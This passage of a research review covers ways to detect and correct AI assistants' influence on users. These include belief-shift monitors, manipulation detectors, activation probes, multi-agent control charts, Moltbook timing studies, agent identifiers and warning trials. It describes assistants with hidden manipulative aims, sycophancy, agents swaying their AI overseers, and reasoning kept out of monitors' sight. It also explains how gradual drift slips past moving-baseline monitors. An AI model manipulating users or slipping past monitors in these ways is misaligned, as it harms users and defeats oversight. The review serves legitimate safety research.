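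A monitor would first need repeated measures of the person. Psychologists already have well-tested questionnaires for loneliness, dependence, values and well-being. Researchers could give these to users at intervals and collect the answers alongside their chat logs. A model could also estimate the answers from what users write. Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations that need checking, since a person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. The questionnaires may also work poorly for people outside the mostly Western cultures that produced them.

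The measurements would then be plotted by date instead of by message count. Between sessions, people change jobs, argue with their families and read the news. Dates at least make it possible to check whether a change in someone followed a conversation or the loss of a job. Mitchell and colleagues add that language models are often bad at reasoning about elapsed time, even when they have the exact dates.

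Finally, the monitor would search the series for turning points. The idea comes partly from clinical research that treats a mental disorder as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, such as poor sleep and worry. The monitor would estimate how fast each measure is changing and whether that change is accelerating, then judge whether the person is heading back to a stable state or towards a harmful one. A provider could use the result to adjust the assistant's instructions during use, or to penalise harmful trajectories in training.

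This would suit a process like the one Ghosh and colleagues modelled, in which belief stays near neutral until feedback passes a threshold. A steady drift has no turning point to find. Even when there is a turning point, it is hard to see in a single person's answers. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.1 point per session was barely as large as its standard error after fifty sessions. If the same total shift happened entirely in the second half, at 0.2 points per session, the slope would change by 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.39. To detect that change, a monitor would need far less noisy measurements or data from many similar users.

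Mitchell and colleagues presented a research agenda but did not test it, and nobody else appears to have published a test of a monitor that combines the three parts. *BeliefShift* (2026) provides some of the material for such a test, with 2,400 constructed histories of 10 to 50 sessions, spaced at least one simulated day apart. Researchers can use these histories to test whether a system notices a drift that was written into them, but not to measure how often real people drift that way without being manipulated, which determines the number of false alarms.

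### Predicting how far someone's views moved

A monitor might also read a conversation and estimate how much it changed the user's mind. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and personality. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

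Participants then had a conversation of 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o. Some had an assistant with no hidden aim. Others had one with a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as making a lonely person more dependent on it, or prosocial, such as supporting the person while preserving their independence. The assistants with hidden aims also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Three of the six versions of the assistant used the participant's profile. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again, and the researchers told them about any hidden aim.

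Ratings moved up or down by just under 16 points on average, though the typical net change was close to zero. Everyone had some kind of conversation, so the study doesn't show how much ratings would have moved without one.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score all the conversations using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and deception. All but one of the scores were almost unrelated to how far people moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was, with a correlation of 0.14. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative cues are a poor guide to influence. The detectors may still recognise manipulative language, as they were designed to do, and using such language may be wrong whether or not it works.

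Asking models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models received the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o scored highest. Adding the person's profile made no consistent difference. GPT-4o's highest correlation, 0.54, was on personalised conversations with a harmful aim. All four models did worst on personalised conversations with a prosocial aim.

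The researchers call this moderate ability, which seems generous for monitoring one person. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, while a monitor that always predicted no change would have been off by just under 16, about the same as the other three models. Part of the correlation may come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has more room to move down than up.

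Errors in one direction would be worse over a long period because they add up. Without profiles, Llama-3.1-70B overestimated changes by 2.8 points on average. A monitor that summed such predictions over forty sessions would report a shift of 112 points on a 100-point scale in someone who had not changed. GPT-4o's average underestimate of 1.3 points is still more than ten times the 0.1 point per session in the earlier example. Shen and colleagues also did not measure whether the changes lasted, so a monitor would have to guess how much had faded before the next session. Asking the user again every few weeks would avoid both problems.

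### Deliberative polls as a standard

Even a monitor that measured belief change perfectly would need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

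The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 people in the US to one of six leading models and one topic. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll.

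Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. People who discussed travel instead showed no such pattern, so conversations about the topic seem to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls and hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened slightly with the chatbots, but the widening did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be the reason, since a flattering chatbot challenges people less than a stranger from the other party would, but they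 did not test this.

The benchmark compares outcomes, although Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural because it relies on a fair process for changing opinions. A chatbot that frightened people into supporting nuclear power would pass if a poll had moved people the same way, and one with better information than the poll's briefing materials could fail. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots and polls may change opinions through different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They also point out that polls go out of date, that experts have to choose the briefing materials, and that the underlying idea of fair influence comes from Western liberal democracy.

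The standard works for whole groups of users. A provider could use it to detect that an update had started to move public opinion in a direction that informed discussion does not. The standard can't settle whether Ruth should have changed her mind about borrowing, because one person may have good reasons to move the other way, and no poll's participants have deliberated about Northgate.

### The model's internal activity

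All of these monitors rely on words or questionnaires. A provider can also search a language model's activations, the numbers it produces as it processes text, for signs of what the model is doing. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a category from the activations. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes probes for persuasion, the persuader's strategy and the target's personality, which researchers can apply at different points in a conversation. The activations came from a model that did not write the conversations, so the probes can show how that model represents a transcript but not whether the speaker had a hidden aim.

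*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports using a model's activations to score its traits, such as how romantic it is, after every turn. The scores changed with the user's messages and with the persona in the system prompt, so a single reading could miss much of how a model behaves over a conversation. The paper also describes showing these changes to users as alerts.

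Anthropic has made this kind of monitoring a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's replies and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

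Internal monitoring looks most promising where a company has told its assistant to hide a goal, because the model has to process that instruction internally. If training left a slight preference for Northgate, there may be no plan to find, and the preference may look much like any other judgement about lenders. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run such a monitor, which for most commercial assistants means the provider.

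### The privacy cost

Following Ruth for six months means keeping a record of her debts, her sleep and her moods, linked to her name or at least to one account. That record would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her, because it shows when she is short of money and what she responds to. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people disclose more in free conversation than they agreed to share, and that removing names doesn't fully solve the problem.

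False alarms would also intrude on people's privacy. With the rates in the earlier example, a service with 100 million conversations a day would wrongly flag about a million of them. If employees reviewed the flags, they would mostly be reading the private conversations of people whom nobody had manipulated. Jiang and colleagues recommend human review or a lower threshold for replies to customers who disclose distress or money worries, because the classifiers miss more manipulation in those replies. That is sensible for detection, but it subjects the most sensitive conversations to more scrutiny than others.

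Mitchell and colleagues suggest two technical protections. Federated logging keeps conversations on users' devices and sends out only summaries. Local differential privacy adds random errors to each report before it leaves the device, so that the provider can estimate an average over many users without being sure about any one of them. This works well for learning whether an agent influences its users in general, but much less well for warning Ruth, because it is designed to stop the provider from knowing about her in particular.

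Long monitoring also weakens the protection. Suppose Ruth's phone reports every week whether she is in financial trouble, but randomly gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. One report reveals fairly little. If her situation stays the same for 25 weeks, the more common answer will be correct over 99% of the time. The designers can add more noise or send fewer reports, but either makes a slow change harder to detect.

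A monitor on Ruth's device could read her full history without sending it to anyone. Jiang and colleagues mention a browser extension as one possible auditor. An extension would not depend on a provider that may be earning the referral fee. But Ruth would have to trust whoever wrote it, and a partner or employer with access to her computer might find six months of conversations in one place.

Consent is harder to obtain for months of monitoring than for one session, because people don't know what they will be telling an assistant months later. Mitchell and colleagues therefore favour dynamic consent, in which people can revise their permission as the monitoring goes on. But users may withdraw just as their conversations become more personal, and the monitor would then miss the sessions in which they may be easiest to influence.

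## Monitoring across many agents and providers

A perfect monitor of Ruth's budget assistant would still miss what her shopping agent, her bank's chatbot and her search assistant tell her. Each company keeps records only of its own agent, and Ruth, who takes part in all the conversations, has no combined log to search. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company can have a full view of its own agents and still not see the wider pattern they belong to. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of two groups of customer-service agents with separate monitoring systems. Each group stays within its normal range, so both monitoring teams report no problem, even if something is wrong across the two groups together.

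Suppose three providers each check 100 of their agents' comparisons of the same three lenders. If the order were random, the lender Northgate would come first about 33 times in each hundred. It comes first 41, 39 and 40 times. Chance could explain any one of these counts, since even the largest has a z of only 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The combined count, 120 out of 300, has a z of about 2.4, which is above the threshold. But as in the earlier example of five providers, nobody has the combined count.

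### Control charts for groups of agents

Control charts come from factory quality control. An inspector regularly measures, say, the width of a bolt, works out the normal range from past measurements, and investigates when a new one falls outside it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the idea to groups of AI agents. A group of agents has no obvious equivalent of a bolt's width, so they construct one:

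1. At regular intervals, the monitor puts the same set of questions to every agent.
2. A language tool called an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers that mean similar things. If an agent answers a question several times, the monitor averages the lists.
3. The monitor calculates how far apart any two agents' lists are. It does the same for one agent at two different times.
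4. A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, places every agent at every time on a map, so that distances on the map match the differences in their answers as closely as possible. An agent whose answers change will move across the map.
5. The monitor then compares the whole cloud of agents at one time with the cloud at every other time, and applies the same kind of scaling to those differences. This gives one point for each time, and the points in order form the group's path.

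In the experiments, the group's position at each time was a single number. The chart takes the average μ and standard deviation σ of past positions and raises an alarm if a new position falls outside

μ ± kσ,

where a larger k means fewer alarms. With k = 3 and positions that follow a bell curve, an undisturbed group sets off a false alarm in about one check out of 370, or roughly once a year if the monitor checks daily.

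Choosing which past positions to use is harder, because agents that learn will drift for good reasons. Helm and colleagues created this kind of drift with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini and 50 questions, ten of which had right answers that changed over time. Each agent started with a different share of the answers and had to get the rest by asking the others. Agents that never revised an answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing, while agents that revised stayed well above that.

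Limits fixed early in the run raised repeated false alarms as the group kept learning. Moving limits, recalculated from the latest 200 rounds, mostly avoided these false alarms. The researchers then had one agent begin to give the others a planted phrase instead of real answers. When it switched quickly, the group's position jumped and the chart with moving limits raised several alarms in a row. The chart raised few alarms when the agent switched gradually, because the limits moved with the group, even though the other agents' accuracy declined and did not recover. In simulations of up to 100,000 agents, with a simple program in place of the language model, the planted phrase also sometimes spread widely without a clear rise in alarms.

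With moving limits, even a sudden change triggers alarms only for a while. Once the latest 200 rounds all come after the change, the chart treats the new behaviour as normal and the alarms stop, even if nobody has investigated them.

According to Helm and colleagues, a monitor with a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, and one with a moving baseline lets slow harm through. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary. Their proof covers only charts with these two kinds of baseline, and it assumes that a healthy group's positions are independent from one round to the next, which was not true even in their own simulation. The conjecture may be too pessimistic for a case like Ruth's, because a monitor of financial advice can compare the agents' recommendations with the interest rates that lenders publish, rather than relying on the agents' past behaviour.

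The researchers also made the published charts by placing all the rounds on one map together, so a group's position in round 400 depended partly on answers it gave later. A live monitor would have to fix the map in advance. The charts don't show which agent has changed, and running a separate chart for each agent would multiply the false alarms.

The method appeals to people outside the companies mainly because it needs no user's records. A consumer group could ask all four of Ruth's assistants the same 50 questions about loans every week. But the assistants would answer without their memory of Ruth, so the group would miss any bias that depends on it.

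### Timing on Moltbook

Outsiders who can't question agents can sometimes monitor what they post. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and its agents soon appeared to be founding a religion and declaring hostility towards humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents were acting on their own and which were being prompted by people. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes each agent on a schedule to read the site and decide whether to post. On Moltbook, these scheduled sessions were at least four hours apart. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular.

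Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.18, while one with gaps of 0.1, 9, 0.5, 14 and 0.4 hours has a coefficient of about 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had fewer than five posts, too few to classify. Li could not trace any of the six most talked-about phenomena, including the religion, to a clearly autonomous account.

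Nobody knows the true labels, so Li looked for confirmation in a security breach that took the site offline for about two days. Owners then had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that people returned first. But the share of accounts with regular timing also jumped, from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the four days after the restart. Li attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. Some of the jump may come from the short window, since accounts tend to look more regular over a few days than over two weeks.

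The finding about coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the 405,707 comments in Li's main count and posted nearly all of theirs on February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than other accounts', so a monitor that searched for repeated text would probably have missed them. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although the varied text would also fit several operators working together. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. Li's full collection covers only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments on the site, so the four accounts' share of the total could have been as low as 3.4%.

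Regular timing can also be a sign of automation rather than autonomy. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) adapts the method to online markets, where it treats regular posting as a sign of automation. On Moltbook, an owner could instruct an agent to promote a product and then leave it to post on schedule, and Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable characters than to independent actors, because their owners' files determine what they believe and discuss. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that no observer can tell whether a single post was the agent's own idea, since a private instruction could have produced the same post at the same time. A reaction too fast for a person to have typed is some evidence of autonomy, but a slower reaction doesn't indicate whether a person was involved.

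*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a longer but smaller study of the same site, followed 11,874 agents for 30 days and looked for several agents acting on one post within minutes of each other. It found that 98.33% of these episodes lasted less than a day. The short durations may reflect the method more than the agents' behavior, because the study searched for bursts soon after a post appeared. It would miss accounts that supported one another once a week for a year. Posts with coordinated activity also received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without it, partly because a burst of comments and votes itself counts as early engagement.

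Control charts and timing analysis can detect agents that have changed or that act together, but neither measures the agents' effect on people. The control-chart experiments involved no people. Li counted comments, and Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often posts appeared in the site's feeds, which doesn't show whether anyone who read the posts changed their mind.

### Proposals for joining the records

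Researchers have proposed several ways to combine what different companies know, but most exist only as designs, standards or simulations. Each needs someone to run it and could miss operators who don't take part.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Data it needs | How an operator could stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Providers or public registries issue them, and websites and other agents check them | A cryptographic key for each agent, ideally linked to a verified owner | Run its own agents without registering them |
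| Attribution along chains of delegation | Each provider, under shared rules | Signed logs that investigators can join across companies | Use an open model on its own computers, so that no provider has the logs |
| Shared incident records | A marketplace or an industry body | Descriptions of what went wrong and how someone noticed | Decline to join, or never look for problems |
| Pooled monitoring | A marketplace or a neutral body | Counts or summaries from every provider | Contribute nothing, or contribute false figures |
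| An observatory for AI influence | Universities, charities and international institutions | Limited platform data, journalism and reports from whistleblowers | Work in private chats or on platforms that share nothing |

### Identifiers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent identifiers as a way to let others check which agent they are dealing with, trace an action afterwards, and help someone step in when an agent causes harm. Companies that develop agents would build the systems that issue credentials, and companies that deploy agents would keep the credentials up to date, including when the underlying model changes.

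*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes one way to identify agents. Each agent has a private key and a matching public key, and its identifier is a fixed-length code computed from the public key. The agent signs every request with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. In a simulation, attackers without credentials failed every time when the system required a signature, and 20% of the time when it had no defences. However, requiring signatures offers little protection against someone who can make more keys. A computer can generate a new pair almost instantly, so one operator could have a thousand valid identifiers.

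Reid and colleagues therefore suggest linking every agent to a verified person or organisation, with no more than one root credential per person. On Moltbook, about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or about 88 agents each, according to its exposed database. If the site had shown who owned each agent, readers could have counted agents with the same owner as one voice. This would have helped because people follow AI advisers most when all of them agree.

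Labels that identify only a group of agents could help too. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents made from the same release share a version tag and a digital fingerprint of the model, so neither can tell those agents apart. If Ruth saw that her four assistants had the same fingerprint, she would know that their agreement was worth less than four independent opinions.

Identity checks also have drawbacks for people. In their warning about swarms, Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting people prove they are real and then post anonymously.

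Coverage will probably remain the largest gap. According to Reid and colleagues, a commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people run themselves, and nobody can compel those people to register. Payment companies have closed part of the gap for purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a payment. That would not help Ruth, who signs for her loan herself. Identifiers also would not show who pays the companies behind her four assistants, so all four could have valid identifiers while Northgate paid for every recommendation.

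### Tracing a recommendation back

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Suppose Ruth's budget assistant asks a comparison agent for a list of lenders, and the comparison agent uses a tool it found in a public directory. If the tool leaves out credit unions, the budget assistant's log would show only that a list of three lenders arrived. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of current standards, found that none covers a delegated task from start to finish. There may also be no person who knows the tool well, because an AI may have written it. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

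Reid and colleagues say that to reconstruct the chain, the companies need a shared way to identify agents and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the company to that version of events, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a security incident in 2026 that had to be traced without such a system. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody established that the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations connected. The paper calls for a protocol that would let the affected party send details of an interaction to the agent's vendor, which would then find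 the run that produced it. This would be less intrusive than a public register because agents wouldn't have to reveal their operators all the time.

This approach suits an intrusion better than Ruth's loan. Hugging Face knew something had happened and wanted to know who was responsible, but Ruth doesn't know that a credit union is missing from her list, so she has no reason to ask for a trace.

### Pooling reports and counts

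Shared incident reports have the same weakness, because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it. They are more useful once a problem has been found. For example, if one provider reported that a comparison tool was leaving out credit unions, the others could check whether their agents used it. Reid and colleagues would make such reports compulsory in marketplaces where companies have agreed on common rules, and elsewhere reporting would be voluntary.

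Pooled monitoring can detect problems before anyone has noticed them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a marketplace where each seller's pricing agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, even though the agents never message each other about them. There may be no agreement in any seller's log, but the marketplace's operator can see the prices rising together and suspend the agents involved. A similar check might detect assistants that have each learned to favour the lender with the fastest payout.

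Companies can sometimes pool figures without revealing them. The three providers at the start of this section could find out that Northgate came first 120 times with a method called secure aggregation. Each pair of providers agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the random numbers are 57, 12 and 30, the providers might publish

41 + 57 − 12 = 86, 39 − 57 + 30 = 12, and 40 + 12 − 30 = 22.

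The published figures add up to 120 because the random numbers cancel out, but none shows a provider's real count. A working system would use much larger random numbers. The total shows that Northgate comes first more often than it would by chance, but not whether Northgate is paying for its position or has the best loans. A provider could also hide the pattern by submitting a false count.

Protecting individual users is harder. To combine everything Ruth's four assistants told her, the companies would need to recognise her in all four sets of records, which would create the detailed profile a manipulator would want. Counts over many users avoid creating such a profile, but they can't be used to warn her.

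Companies will probably use AI systems to read much of this material because there is too much of it for people. But Smith, Guo and colleagues found in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) that agents can sway the AI systems that oversee them.

### An observatory for AI influence

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would collect evidence of influence campaigns in a standard form. Platforms would supply narrowly defined data in a form that protects users' privacy, and approved researchers would analyse it in a secure setting. Journalists, civil-society groups and whistleblowers would add evidence that platforms don't have or don't want to share. An impartial international body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use in their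 own enforcement.

The observatory would focus on whether accounts are authentic and independent, so it wouldn't have to judge which political claims are true. It would still have to distinguish a swarm from a real grassroots campaign, in which many people also post similar things at once. Schroeder and colleagues also expect political resistance. Politicians are often among the biggest sources of misleading information, and fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms earn money from.

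Unlike a single company's monitor, a network of independent groups could compare activity on several platforms, and no platform could quietly drop an investigation. But the network is designed for public campaigns, so it would get Ruth's conversations with her assistants only if she or a whistleblower handed them over.

### What the funders consider missing

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), researchers lack tools to predict, measure and monitor the new behaviour that can emerge when large groups of agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* limits each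 grant to $1 million.

Schmidt Sciences' call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* identifies the lack of realistic test environments as the first bottleneck. To compare monitoring methods, researchers need environments where many advanced agents can interact over long periods with real tools, memories and budgets. Current tests are far from this. Helm and colleagues, for example, used five agents that answered questions from a small database.

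In the call, Schmidt Sciences also asks for work on most of the proposals above. It wants ways to update and cancel identifiers even when someone copies, modifies or merges an agent. It also wants infrastructure for tracking incidents, and ways to trace a failure through a chain of delegation to a particular agent. For detecting collusion, it wants methods that work from partial records, ideally with tools that protect privacy. It prefers to strengthen the systems that agents already use, since replacements would struggle to compete with established ones.

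None of the call's four research areas covers how groups of agents change what people believe or choose. A test environment with only agents could show how four assistants come to recommend the same lender, but researchers would need to study people to find out how many take the loan.

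## Warnings, disclosure, design changes and law as corrections

Suppose a monitor has found that Ruth's assistant favours Northgate. Someone can then try to stop the influence, tell Ruth about it, or undo the effect it has already had on her. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. If the provider quietly fixes the assistant in October, Ruth still has her 12% loan. If a warning appears in June but the recommendations continue, she has to resist them in every later session. Most recent trials test ways of telling people about influence, probably because a researcher can add a label to a chatbot much more easily than change how a company trains its models.

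### Stopping the influence

A provider can stop an influence at its source by withdrawing a model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, by filtering what a model learns from, or by penalising shifts in users' preferences during training. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler measure, an extra instruction. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the instructions also required accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by only 4.6 points, while arguing against the theory worked about as well as before. The share of plainly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies fell from 23% to 6%. The two versions ran in separate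 studies, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap.

Nearly all the theories were false, so a model that couldn't invent evidence could offer much less support for them. The same instruction would not help Ruth, whose assistant never told her anything false. She would benefit more from a rule about what the assistant includes, such as one requiring it to compare every lender she has mentioned and rank them by total cost. Nobody could write such a simple rule for advice about whether to leave a job. A provider that earns the referral fee also has little reason to add the rule unless someone requires it to.

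### Labels that identify a machine

The simplest form of disclosure is to label AI output. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues ran with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Participants read a short AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some saw a label saying that an AI model wrote it, some saw one saying that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92% of participants said they believed the label.

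Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversation. In July 2026 they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy and conceal that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. The trial ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. In every group, 98% to 99% of people already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them no new information.

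### Disclosing the motive

A third group in the same trial saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more, rated the chatbot as colder, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They didn't leave the conversation sooner, so shorter exposure can't explain the difference. The card revealed the motive, the method and the concealment together, so the trial doesn't show which of them mattered.

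*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a general warning that people can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that the systems may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning alone reduced the change in their political views by about 46%. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which position the AI system would argue for, which made no detectable further difference. This may be because a chatbot that is arguing for something usually reveals its side within a reply or two. The reductions were modest in absolute terms, averaging about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

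A motive matters partly because it is news to people, whereas the source usually isn't. It also changes how much a recommendation is worth as evidence. As in the earlier example, one recommendation from an adviser that picks the better of two lenders 70% of the time should make Ruth 70% sure of Northgate. Learning that the adviser is a machine with the same record changes nothing. But suppose she learns that there is an even chance it would have recommended Northgate regardless. It then recommends Northgate with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if Northgate is better, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is worse, so she should be only

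0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65) ≈ 57%

sure.

By the same arithmetic, someone who reads a general warning before talking to an honest adviser could discount good advice too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging. But every AI system in their experiments was trying to persuade, so they couldn't tell whether warned people would still accept a sound recommendation.

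Quoting the instructions also works only if they contain the motive. If Ruth's assistant had acquired its bias in training, an honest provider could publish all of its instructions without mentioning Northgate. A dishonest provider could leave out the line about Northgate, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Publishing a measurement, such as how often the assistant puts each lender first, would be more useful for an unintended bias. None of these trials tested such a notice.

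### Alerts during the conversation

Software can alert people when it detects manipulation, rather than warning them in advance. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an assistant that used ten scripted manipulation tactics. For example, it complimented the user's taste before making a suggestion, or warmly described a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative. A separate AI classifier read each exchange, and when it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat window barked, named the kind of tactic and asked a question to make the user think again.

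| Group (30 people each) | Steered choices that people followed |
|---|---|
| No dog | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Barks that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Barks that required a written reply | 63.0% |

In the group with dismissable barks, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% in the group without the dog. No other group differed significantly from the group without the dog. The researchers had expected the written reply to help most, but it had no detectable benefit. With 30 people in each group, the other differences could be real or due to chance.

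The barks changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. Across the five groups, 80% of participants never flagged any of the scripted tactics, and people who could dismiss the barks gave no higher ratings afterwards of how much manipulation there had been. People may be able to resist steering without recognising it, or the barking may just have made them refuse suggestions more often. The dog barked at an average of four of the 18 ordinary replies, so about a third of its barks were false alarms when judged against the researchers' script. The published compliance rates cover only steered choices, so readers can't tell from them whether the barking also put people off good suggestions. Some of the steered choices may also have been good ones, because a compliment before a suggestion doesn't make the suggestion bad.

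The DISARM interface, which Smith and colleagues tested with 488 Americans, goes further by revealing the agent's hidden aim as well as its tactic. Every participant asked for advice from an agent with a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half saw a notice after the third reply warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and users could open a tag to see the tactic, the words that used it and the incentive it might serve. People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the agent's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

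This large effect depends on information that a real monitor would rarely have. The agent had to choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than by chance. The trial therefore shows what alerts could achieve with access to the manipulator's plans. The barking dog is closer to what an outsider could build now.

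Even with the alerts, people offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. The alerts lowered people's opinion of the agent's ethics and reliability more than their intention to follow its advice. *Sensed but Not Told* reports a similar pattern in earlier research, in which disclosure often changes how people rate AI content more readily than what they select or share. Smith and colleagues worry that alerts could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative agent. They suggest that a user's objection should trigger a change in the agent or a transfer to one without the same incentive.

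Alerts also influence people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that whoever runs the monitor could use it to steer people, who might not notice that either. They want independent audits of monitors, and monitoring software that runs on the user's own device.

### Shoppers who knew and bought anyway

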